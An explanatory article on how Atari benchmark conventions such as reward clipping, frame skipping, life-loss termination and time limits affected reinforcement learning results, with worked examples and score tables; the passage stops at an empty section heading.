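# How Atari benchmark conventions shaped the conclusions of reinforcement learning research

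## What is the Arcade Learning Environment, and how is an agent tested on it?

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a computer program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. It sends the program's joystick commands to Stella, an emulator of the console, and returns the screen image and any change in the score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) presented it as a way to evaluate general-purpose AI. It has since become a standard test in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

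Besides choosing a game, a researcher testing a program on the ALE must decide how long each joystick command lasts, whether a ten-point gain counts for more than a one-point gain during learning, when an episode ends, and whose score to use as the human standard. These choices don't follow from the games or from reinforcement learning theory. They are conventions that researchers share mostly by habit, and many go back to the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an algorithm that DeepMind published between 2013 and 2015. When papers follow different conventions, comparisons between them become unreliable. Researchers first discussed this problem at a workshop in 2015, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017).

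### Reinforcement learning in outline

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is what it acts on, here a game running in the emulator. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which in the ALE is the change in the game score. An episode is one run of play from reset to finish. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

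Most agents do not maximise the plain sum of rewards. They maximise a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set it to 0.99 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper that gave DQN its final form. A point 100 steps from now then counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a point today, and at the usual pace 100 steps is less than seven seconds of Atari play. Published scores, however, are undiscounted totals for an episode, so researchers grade the agent on a different quantity from the one it trains on. Machado and colleagues report that agents trained with discounting generally do better even on the undiscounted total.

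DQN learns action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew these values exactly would only have to pick the action with the highest one. It starts with poor guesses, so Q-learning, the method underneath DQN, corrects each guess towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

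Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the agent values an action at 9, takes it, scores 1, and values its best next action at 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so training pushes the estimate up from 9. If the episode ends at that step, there is no next action to value, so the target is just 1. The reward and the end-of-episode signal therefore directly affect what the agent learns, and DQN's designers altered both.

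### What the ALE measures, and how DQN made it famous

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, meaning whether one method could do well on many tasks that its designers had not built or studied individually. Atari games suited this purpose because they vary widely, challenge people, and were made by commercial developers with no thought of AI research. Using other people's games guarded against researchers unintentionally writing a test that favoured a particular method. The games were also practical to use. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) points out that most are short and show a score that can serve directly as the reward, whereas later consoles moved towards longer games without scores.

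Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others, so that the methods were not judged on games they had been tuned for. They measured performance by game score throughout. Score is an imperfect measure because an agent in some games can collect many points by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would call the aim of the game. Machado and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but adopt the same measure.

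The ALE became widely known through DQN. Earlier Atari agents relied on hand-designed features, such as a separate channel for each screen colour. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) instead fed screen images to a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to pictures, and trained it by Q-learning. It beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In the 2015 DQN paper, which extended the test to 49 games, DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats the step from raw pixels to joystick actions as a major achievement.

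In these experiments, "general" meant that Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture, learning algorithm and numerical settings for every game, though they trained a new network for each of the 49. They chose the settings through an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), because a systematic search would have taken too much computing time, and then kept them fixed for the other 44.

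Two other parts of the method kept learning stable. The agent stored its latest million experiences and trained on random batches of 32, so it did not learn from runs of similar, consecutive moments of play. A second copy of the network, refreshed only at intervals, supplied the values in the target, so the target did not shift with every update to the main network.

Later researchers who wanted to compare their results with DQN's also copied its experimental setup. *JAXtari* (October 2026), a high-speed version of the ALE, still comes with almost the same preprocessing that DQN users had in 2015.

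### One decision, from screen to joystick

Suppose an agent playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, has just chosen "left". The emulator produces 60 frames per second, each 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours.

In frame skipping, the software repeats the agent's chosen action, such as "left", for four frames before the agent chooses again, so the agent decides 15 times a second. The software adds up any points scored during those frames, as *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) describes. Researchers adopted frame skipping for speed, because running the emulator takes much less computation than choosing an action. A skip of four lets the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues used a skip of four for every game except Space Invaders, where they used three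 because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible with the longer skip.

The software keeps the last two of the four frames and merges them by taking the higher value at each pixel. The 2015 paper introduced this frame pooling because the console could display only a few moving objects at once, so some games drew certain objects on even frames and others on odd ones. The slow-fading phosphor in old televisions hid the flicker from human players, but a single captured frame can be missing a ball or an enemy.

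Next the software converts the merged picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, which reduces 100,800 colour values to 7,056 brightness values. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues cropped the picture to a square only because the graphics-card code they used for convolutions expected square inputs. The 2015 version rescaled the whole screen instead of cropping it, but kept the 84 by 84 format.

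The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The software therefore stacks the newest processed picture with the three before it, which together cover about a quarter of a second. Even with four pictures, the agent observes only part of the game's internal state. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) argues that authors should state this explicitly, because the number of frames skipped and stacked is part of the problem they set the agent.

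The network takes the stack as input and outputs one value per available action. The agent normally picks the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it picks one at random so that it keeps trying alternatives. DQN lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 early in training and used 0.05 in testing. The emulator receives the chosen action, and the cycle repeats.

The software also clips rewards during training, turning any gain into 1 and any loss into −1 and leaving 0 unchanged. Games differ enormously in how many points they award, and clipping let Mnih and colleagues use one learning rate for all of them. They acknowledged that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large reward from a small one. Published scores are still calculated from the unclipped rewards.

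Much of this processing happens in wrappers, layers of code between the agent and the ALE, and their effects can compound. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combined the ALE's own four-frame skip with a wrapper's four-frame skip, so each action lasted 16 frames. The paper reported this as a departure from the standard protocol.

### Eighteen actions, or fewer

The joystick has nine positions: centre, four directions and four diagonals. The player can hold each position with or without pressing the fire button, which makes 18 actions. In many games, some of these actions are redundant. In Phoenix, a shooting game, pushing the stick up and to the left does the same as pushing it left. The ALE therefore also offers a "minimal" set for each game that leaves out the redundant actions. The minimal set for Phoenix has only eight.

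Bellemare and colleagues provided the minimal action sets but did not use them in their experiments. DQN used reduced sets of 4 to 18 actions, depending on the game, and Mnih and colleagues listed the number of actions among the few pieces of prior knowledge they gave the agent. The reduced set is now the default in Gymnasium, a widely used library, according to the Farama Foundation's *Atari* documentation. Even a minimal set can contain duplicates. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* that the six actions for Pong are three paddle movements, each with or without fire.

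### The conventions

The table lists the main conventions. Frame skipping is older than the ALE, and Machado and colleagues trace it to work by Yavar Naddaf in 2010. They credit Nair and colleagues (2015) with starting test games from positions that human players had reached. Several of the conventions add randomness because the emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. Software libraries differ in which of these settings they turn on by default.

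| Convention | What it does | Who introduced it | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | Holds each action for several frames, now usually four | Naddaf, 2010; Bellemare and colleagues used five, DQN four | Both |
| Frame pooling | Merges two successive frames to remove flicker | Mnih and colleagues, 2015 | Both |
| Greyscale, 84 × 84 | Removes colour and shrinks the picture | Mnih and colleagues, 2013 | Both |
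| Frame stacking | Gives the agent the last four processed pictures | Mnih and colleagues, 2013 | Both |
| Minimal action set | Leaves out joystick actions with no distinct effect | Bellemare and colleagues | Both |
| Reward clipping | Limits each reward to between −1 and 1 | Mnih and colleagues, 2013 | Training |
| Life-loss termination | Signals the end of an episode when the player loses one life | Mnih and colleagues, 2015 | Training |
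| No-op starts | Begins with up to 30 "do nothing" actions, the number chosen at random | Mnih and colleagues, 2015 | Evaluation; in many libraries, both |
| Human starts | Begins from a position taken from human play | Nair and colleagues, 2015 | Evaluation |
| Sticky actions | Repeats the previous action with a fixed probability, usually 0.25 | Machado and colleagues | Both |
| Time limit | Stops an episode after 5 minutes of play, or 30 in much later work | Bellemare and colleagues | Both; in DQN's case, evaluation |
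| Human-normalised score | Rescales a score against random and human play | Mnih and colleagues, 2015 | Reporting |

### Scores and training budgets

After training a DQN agent, Mnih and colleagues had it play each game 30 times for up to five minutes and averaged the scores. Raw averages are hard to compare, since a good score in Pong is 20 and a good score in Beam Rider runs to thousands. Bellemare and colleagues had already proposed rescaling each game between two reference scores. The DQN paper chose random play for the lower one and its own professional tester for the upper one:

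human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play thus scores 0 and the human reference scores 1, or 100%. The 2013 paper reports Beam Rider scores of 354 for random play, 7,456 for its human expert and 4,092 for DQN. DQN's normalised score is (4,092 − 354) / (7,456 − 354) = 3,738 / 7,102, or about 53%. The scale has no upper limit. For Breakout, the same paper reports 1.2 for random play, 31 for the human and 168 for DQN, which gives DQN a normalised score of about 560%.

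Researchers also have to define the random player. In 2015, it chose a new action every sixth frame, or ten times a second, which is about as fast as a person can press the fire button.

Researchers measure training in either frames or agent steps, and with a frame skip of four, each step covers four frames. The standard training length since DQN is 200 million frames, or 50 million steps, which is about 38.6 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Mnih and colleagues reported "50 million frames" and around 38 days. Their "frames" must be agent steps, because 50 million emulator frames last less than ten days. Castro gives the correct numbers of frames and steps but misprints the playing time as 38 hours instead of the 38 days that Machado and colleagues give.

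Researchers studying how quickly agents learn now often use a much smaller budget. Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows 100,000 agent steps on each of 26 games. That is 400,000 frames per game, or about 1.9 hours of play, which is one five-hundredth of the DQN budget.

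## What does an agent learn when every reward is clipped?

Clipping changes the goal of training. DQN's designers trained it on clipped rewards but evaluated it on the original game score. How much this matters depends on the game. In Pong, every reward is already 1 or −1, so clipping has no effect, but in Ms. Pac-Man it makes eating a ghost worth no more than eating a pellet.

### Why DQN needed clipping

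The temporal-difference error is the gap between DQN's estimate and its target. Larger errors produce larger adjustments to the network's weights. The learning rate scales every adjustment, so a rate that works in Pong can destabilize training in a game that awards thousands of points at a time. A rate low enough for that game would barely change the weights in Pong.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that, under plain gradient descent, updates to the network's last layer grow in proportion to the targets, while updates to all the earlier layers grow with the square of the targets. Multiplying every reward by a thousand therefore multiplies the updates to most of the network by a million. DQN avoided this by clipping the rewards, and it also clipped the temporal-difference errors to the same range.

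### Pellets and ghosts

If every non-zero reward in a game is at least one point in size, clipping turns the score into a count of scoring events, where each gain adds 1 and each loss subtracts 1. The agent then maximises the discounted count. The count is slightly inaccurate when the software adds up the points from four frames before clipping, because two events in the same agent step count as one.

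In *Ms. Pac-Man*, clipping hides the differences in value between pellets, power pellets and ghosts. The player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and a power pellet briefly makes the ghosts edible. A pellet is worth 10 points according to the manual for the Atari version and the scoring table in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), although Van Hasselt and colleagues give 25. A power pellet is worth 50, and the four ghosts are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 in the order the player catches them.

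Compare two short stretches of play:

| What the agent eats | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five pellets | 50 | 5 |
| One power pellet, then all four ghosts | 3,050 | 5 |

The ghost chain is worth 61 times as many points as the pellets, but their clipped rewards are equal before discounting. Discounting then favours whichever is nearer. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ghost 40 steps away is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, while a pellet one step away is worth 0.99. An agent that learned its clipped task perfectly would often ignore the ghost. Chasing ghosts is also dangerous, since they turn deadly again when the power pellet wears off, and eating one earns no more clipped reward than eating a pellet. Bonus fruit is clipped in the same way, so a banana worth 5,000 points in the game gives a reward of 1 in training.

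### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to drop clipping and still use one learning rate for every game. Their method, Pop-Art ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the targets. The algorithm takes three steps for each new target Y.

1. It updates a running mean, μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY, and a running mean of squares, ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY². The scale is σ = √(ν − μ²). The constant β sets how quickly old targets fade from the averages.
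2. It adjusts the last layer to cancel the effect of the new statistics. That layer computes a normalised value n = w·h + b from the features h supplied by the rest of the network, and the action value in real points is Q = σn + μ. When the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, the algorithm sets w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.
3. It trains the network by gradient descent towards the normalised target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

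Suppose μ is 20, σ is 10, w·h is 0.4 and b is 0.1. The normalised value is 0.5 and the action value is 10 × 0.5 + 20 = 25. A few large rewards then push μ to 40 and σ to 50. Without step 2, the unchanged normalised value of 0.5 would give an action value of 50 × 0.5 + 40 = 65, although the agent has learned nothing new about this situation. Step 2 changes w·h to 0.08 and b to −0.38, so the normalised value becomes −0.30 and the action value stays at 50 × (−0.30) + 40 = 25.

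The statistics change before the network trains, so even a reward far larger than any before it cannot cause an enormous update. The normalised target always lies within ±√((1 − β)/β), which is about ±100 when β is 0.0001.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested step 2 on a small non-game problem. A network had to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into integers, and once every thousand examples it received 65,535 instead. Ordinary gradient descent was stable through these spikes only at a low learning rate, so the network hardly improved between them. Rescaling alone allowed a higher rate, but each spike spoiled the predictions for the small numbers. Full Pop-Art avoided both problems.

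### Gains and losses on 57 games

For the Atari test, the same researchers used Double DQN, a refinement of DQN that chooses the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy. They compared the usual version, which clipped rewards and errors, with one that clipped neither and one that used Pop-Art instead of clipping.

"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" reports the median size of the gradient, the quantity that the learning rate multiplies, over training for each game. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of games, these medians spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, which is too wide a range for any single learning rate to suit. They spanned almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art, from about 1 to 20. The range was still wide with clipping because clipping equalises the size of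 rewards but not how often they come, so a game with constant small gains still produces much larger values than one with rare gains.

After 200 million frames, Pop-Art scored at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was 0.4 percentage points in Pop-Art's favour. Scores on individual games differed a great deal between the two agents, as this selection of raw scores shows. The figures for random play, the human and the clipped agent come from an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues.

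| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 98 | 1,172 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 4,757 | 7,492 | 483 |

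The paper also reports a mean gain of 34 percentage points, which deserves little weight. On Video Pinball, the human beat random play by only 1,411 points, so the normalised scores for that game are very large. Applying the paper's formula to its own table gives a mean loss of more than 250 percentage points. The 34-point gain appears only if the random score on Video Pinball is 0 instead of the 16,257 in the table.

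Some of the changes in score came from changes in strategy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts, which raised the human-normalised score from about 36% to 70%. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points over a full game, even though it looks like worse play. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor, because both agents looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead and could not weigh a quick bonus against surviving longer.

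"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" gives a general explanation for Pop-Art's lower scores on some games: unclipped rewards change the nature of the problem. This explanation fits Time Pilot better than Star Gunner or Wizard of Wor, where the Pop-Art agent scored below random play. An agent pursuing points by a different strategy should still beat random play, so on those two games it more likely failed to learn.

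### One network for all 57 games

Differences in reward scale cause more problems when a single network has to learn every game. DQN trained a separate network for each game, so a high-scoring game could not interfere with a low-scoring one. In a shared network, the games with the largest and most frequent rewards produce the largest updates, and the others get little of the network's capacity.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by giving each game its own μ and σ. It built on IMPALA, a DeepMind system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to one central learner. IMPALA is an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The estimates were specific to each game during training, but the part that chose actions never received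 the game's identity and had to infer it from the screen. The learned statistics varied widely between games, with μ rising above 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passing 15 in Bowling.

| Median human-normalised score, 57 games | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, random starts | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| PopArt-IMPALA, random starts | 110.7% | 107.0% |
| IMPALA, human starts | 28.5% | 1.0% |
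| PopArt-IMPALA, human starts | 101.5% | 93.7% |

The paper's text gives 101% for PopArt-IMPALA without clipping, which matches neither unclipped figure in its results table. Any of these figures contrasts clearly with the baseline, because the shared network learned nothing on at least half the games without clipping or Pop-Art. Separate value estimates for each game add some capacity to the network, so Hessel and colleagues also trained a version of IMPALA with these estimates but without the rescaling. It did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so the extra capacity did not cause the improvement.

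### Replacing one heuristic at a time

By 2019 clipping was one of several hand-made settings in the standard Atari agent, and few researchers had systematically measured how much such settings contributed. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) built an agent with learned or adaptive components in place of four of them. Pop-Art replaced clipping, and the agent learned its own discount factor and how long to hold each action. A network with memory read the full-colour screen instead of the usual stack of greyscale frames.

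They then changed one component at a time. For each of the four, they compared the fully adaptive agent with two variants, one that used the traditional DQN setting for that component and one that had neither the traditional setting nor its adaptive replacement. The other three components stayed adaptive. They averaged each game's results over eight seeds and took the median human-normalised score across 57 games.

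The agent that learned from raw scores did very badly, even though its optimiser and a cap on gradient size should have partly protected it from differences in scale. Pop-Art did far better, and clipping did better still, keeping what the paper calls "a significant edge". Clipping was the only one of the four traditional settings with a clear advantage over its replacement. However, Pop-Art beat clipping by a wide margin on several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy.

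The design may have favored clipping, because the researchers chose the learning rate on an early version of the agent that had none of the adaptive components, and they did little tuning afterwards. But Pop-Art is meant to make such tuning unnecessary, so the lack of it can excuse only part of the gap.

### Does counting suit Atari?

Hessel and colleagues suggest in the 2019 paper that clipping does more than fix the scale of rewards, because in many Atari games collecting rewards frequently is a very good proxy for scoring many points. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Return-based Scaling* and offer some evidence. They trained an agent with ten sets of action values, five for clipped rewards and five for raw ones, and before each episode the agent chose the set that seemed most likely to produce a high raw score. A good part of its advantage over an agent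 with a single set of values seemed to come from the option of pursuing clipped rewards, which was sometimes the better way to earn points.

Most comparisons between clipping and Pop-Art cannot show how much counting rewards helps, because they change both the agent's goal and the method of controlling scale. PopArt-IMPALA comes closer to separating the two, because both of its versions used Pop-Art and only the rewards differed. Clipping raised the median by 3.7 percentage points with random starts and by 7.8 with human starts. Plain IMPALA's median, by contrast, was 59.7% with clipping and almost zero without it. On this evidence, most of the benefit of clipping came from controlling scale, and counting added a modest amount. However, the agent and the shared network differ from DQN's, so the proportions may not be the same for DQN.

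Counting rewards also doesn't suit some games. Schaul and colleagues name Bowling and Skiing as impossible to solve with clipped rewards. In Skiing every step brings a large negative reward, which clipping turns into −1 whatever its size. The 2016 scores support the claim for Bowling, where Pop-Art reached 102 and the clipped agent 68, against 161 for the human. They don't support it for Skiing, where the clipped agent scored higher (−9,022) than Pop-Art (−13,585), so access to the true rewards was not enough to learn the game.

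Clipping can also protect an agent from quirks in the software. The score counter in Asterix has six digits and returns to zero at a million points, so an agent that plays well enough to reach that score receives a reward of −1,000,000. Clipping changes that to −1. Pop-Art tracks recent targets closely, so these events made its scale jump suddenly, and Schaul and colleagues saw its performance collapse repeatedly.

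Counting rewards therefore relies on knowledge about Atari, where designers tended to reward players often and for making progress. Van Hasselt and colleagues had already objected to clipping on these grounds, since tasks outside Atari may not reward progress in the same way.

### Other ways to control scale

A value transform compresses large values and leaves the rewards themselves unchanged. One common version is

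f(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

The network learns f of the action value, and the algorithm applies the inverse whenever it needs the value in points. A value of 10 becomes about 2.3 and a value of 1,600 becomes about 40.6, so a ratio of 160 to 1 shrinks to about 17 to 1. The larger value stays larger, which clipping does not guarantee. Schaul and colleagues note that the transform shifts the emphasis of learning, because it shrinks large errors much more than small ones.

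Their own method, return-based scaling, divides each temporal-difference error by a number σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E(G²)

R is the reward, G is the discounted return, and the discount γ varies because it drops to zero when an episode ends. The algorithm estimates all three terms from everything the agent has experienced so far, so a single unusual event has little effect and there is no constant to tune. Schaul and colleagues tested it on 57 games with one seed. It made no meaningful difference for an agent with a single set of action values, probably because the optimiser, Adam, already compensated for differences in scale. It greatly improved an agent with ten sets, whose errors would otherwise have differed in size by a factor of a hundred or more. Among single-set agents, clipping still produced the highest mean score.

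Recent agents replace clipping in different ways. DreamerV3 learns a model of each game and practises inside it. When it improves its policy, it divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It also predicts rewards and values on a compressed scale. Disco103, an automatically discovered learning rule, reached state-of-the-art results on Atari in 2025. It applies the square-root transform above and then spreads each value over 601 fixed points between −300 and 300, according to Luo's *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026).

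Luo also multiplied the rewards of Catch, a very simple game, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Disco103 kept at least 80% of the best possible score at every factor. When Luo repeatedly erased the rule's internal memory of earlier training, it reached 80% only for factors of 1 and above. In a related test, Pop-Art raised a standard actor-critic agent's normalised score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were a thousand times too large, but did almost nothing when they were too small.

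Other recent work uses simpler rules. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) scales each task's rewards according to the largest return its agent has seen on that task so far. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) trains its agents on normalised rewards. *ARROW* (2026) uses a fixed multiplier for each game, set by hand, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing, after an automatic nonlinear method hurt performance on single games. Unlike clipping, these multipliers preserve the relative value of rewards within a game, but they require earlier training runs on every game. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (March 2026) still clips rewards to −1, 0 and 1 for training and reports raw scores.

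### One algorithm for every game?

Mnih and colleagues presented DQN's constant settings as evidence that the method could handle a variety of games "without incorporating game-specific information". The claim is true in the narrow sense that they applied the same clipping rule to every game.

Reward clipping built in information about Atari games as a group. It removed one of the main differences between them, the size of their rewards, before learning began, and it replaced each game's scoring with a substitute that happens to work well on this console. DQN showed that one algorithm with one set of hyperparameters could learn many games after its designers had put the rewards on a common scale, but not that it could learn from the games' own scoring. Gradient measurements from 2016 suggest that it could not have done so with a single learning rate.

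Clipping also makes DQN's individual scores harder to interpret. A low published score in Ms. Pac-Man could mean that the agent learned poorly, or that it successfully learned to collect pellets, which its training rewarded.

Pop-Art better supported the broader claim. With it, Double DQN could learn from unclipped rewards using the same settings on all 57 games, and it matched the clipped agent overall, though not on Star Gunner or Wizard of Wor. PopArt-IMPALA trained a single network on all the games with unclipped rewards, and its median score across them was above human level from random starts. Its training procedure automatically adjusted the learning rate and a few other settings during training across a population of 24 agents, but each agent used the same values for every game.

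## How does the rule for ending an episode change the score?

The rule for ending an episode changes the future term γ max Q(s′, a′) in DQN's learning target, whereas reward clipping changes the reward r. Ending an episode when the agent loses a life changes the future term during training. A time limit does too, and it also limits how many points the agent can score in a test.

### Losing a life

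In many Atari games the player has several lives. The 2013 ALE benchmarks ended an episode only when the game was over, while DQN training ended an episode whenever the agent lost a life. In the usual implementation, a wrapper sends the end-of-episode signal when the life counter falls but leaves the game running, so the next training episode begins with the next life. The wrapper resets the emulator only after the last life. Evaluation still runs until the game is over, so published scores cover all the lives.

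Suppose an agent is hit, earns nothing on that step, and starts its next life in a situation worth 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future term is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. Life-loss termination replaces it with 0, as if the agent could never score again.

Life-loss termination makes danger much easier to learn. Suppose dodging would have led to a situation worth 20.5. Without life-loss termination, the target is about 20.3 for dodging and 19.8 for being hit, so a network with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily rank them wrongly. With life-loss termination, and the other estimates unchanged, the targets are 20.3 and 0. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016) define the action gap as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, and argue that a larger gap protects an agent from errors in its estimates.

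Discounting is one reason the gap is so small without the rule. Losing a life reduces the score mainly by ending the game sooner, and the end may be far off. If a minute of play remains, the end is 900 agent steps away, and a point at that distance is discounted to 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. Machado and colleagues note that agents often struggle to learn what losing a life means when episodes end only at game over.

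Life-loss termination can also change which action looks best. Suppose the agent can grab a bonus worth 1 but will be hit as it does so. Without the rule, the target for grabbing it is 1 + 19.8 = 20.8, which is higher than the target for dodging. With the rule, the target for grabbing it is 1, so dodging looks better. The methods in *Increasing the Action Gap* widen the gap with a mathematical guarantee that the best action stays best, but life-loss termination has no such guarantee. Whether it helps the final score depends on the game, because an agent trained without it may undervalue its lives, while an agent trained with it learns as if losing any life ended the game.

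The rule also relies on game-specific information, the life counter. Machado and colleagues recommend using only the game-over signal for this reason, and because they doubt that the life signal is useful. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, agree, and call comparisons between agents trained with and without the life signal unfair. They also describe a drawback of training without it. In some games the player must press a certain button, usually fire, to continue after losing a life, and an agent that has not learned this can sit idle for long periods and fill its memory with useless experience. They still think that a general agent should learn to press the button.

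### Does life-loss termination hurt performance?

Machado and colleagues recommend against using the life signal, citing a finding that it can harm an agent's performance. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues reported that finding in an appendix to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). They describe it as anecdotal and limit it to one game, Montezuma's Revenge, and they say the life signal helps agents reach high scores in some other games.

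Montezuma's Revenge is a hard test of exploration. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and return to open a door. The agent, A3C+, was an actor-critic method that received a small bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen. The appendix gives these average scores after 200 million frames:

| Version of the game | Life-loss termination | Game over only |
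|---|---|---|
| With random repeats of the previous action | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| Deterministic | 273.70 | 273.70 |

With random repeats, the agent scored almost eight times as much when episodes ended only at game over. The two deterministic scores match to the second decimal place, which is very unlikely for separately trained agents, so one of them is probably a misprint. According to the appendix, the main experiments with random repeats did not use the life signal, but its full results table lists 142.50 for them, the score that the text gives for agents trained with the signal. The table is therefore a poor guide to the signal's effect on other games.

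The explanation in the appendix is more general than the evidence. Bellemare and colleagues point out that in most games losing a life is very different from starting again. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who dies in a distant room continues from that room. An agent trained with life-loss termination gives no value to what it could still do there, including earning exploration bonuses, so it undervalues risky exploration. This would explain a large drop in score in a game that depends on exploration, but it doesn't imply a similar drop in a shooting game where every life is much the same.

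In 2025, Castro compared the two rules more directly by training DQN with and without life-loss termination, using five seeds for each. He found that the choice can greatly affect performance, and he complains that popular software libraries use different defaults.

Most comparisons between papers cannot isolate the effect of this rule, because authors tend to change several settings together. *Increasing the Action Gap*, for example, reports one experiment that copied DQN's original setup, including ending an episode when a life is lost, and another that withheld all information about lives. DQN did worse in the second, but that experiment also repeated actions at random and trained for half as many frames.

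### Five minutes, 30 minutes or no limit

Machado and colleagues kept the five-minute episode limit from DQN's evaluation, which is 18,000 frames, or 4,500 decisions with a frame skip of four. Rainbow, which combines DQN with six later improvements, was evaluated with a 30-minute limit (108,000 frames, or 27,000 decisions).

The time limit makes no difference to an agent that dies after two minutes. But in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent may never die. Its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so it gets about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five without playing any better.

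A time limit also hides differences between strong agents. Toromanoff and colleagues note that the published scores of Rainbow and two other leading algorithms, Ape-X and IQN, are almost the same on several games, including Atlantis and Video Pinball. All three survive until the time limit and score about as much as it allows. As agents improve, this happens in more games, making those games less useful for comparison.

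To measure the effect of the time limit, Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and their own variant, Rainbow-IQN, for 200 million frames per game and recorded scores at five minutes, at 30 minutes and without a limit. They compared the scores with human world records on 58 games, using a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the record.

| Time allowed | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow: games above the record | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean | Rainbow-IQN: games above the record |
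|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Removing the five-minute limit raised Rainbow's median by about a fifth and its mean by almost two thirds, which is enough to obscure an improvement in the algorithm. Rainbow-IQN had the higher median under every limit, but its five-minute median equals Rainbow's 30-minute median, so comparing only those two figures would make the agents look equally good. The full comparison used one seed, so the gap between the two algorithms is less certain than the effect of the limit.

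The means without a time limit also depend on an arbitrary choice of score for unfinished games. Rainbow was still scoring after 100 hours of Atlantis and Defender, so it had no final score on either game. Toromanoff and colleagues counted each as 200% of the record. The two games contribute 2 × 200 / 58, or about 6.9 percentage points, to Rainbow's mean of 24.54%. Had each counted as 100%, the mean would have been about 21.1%.

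### The Atlantis scores

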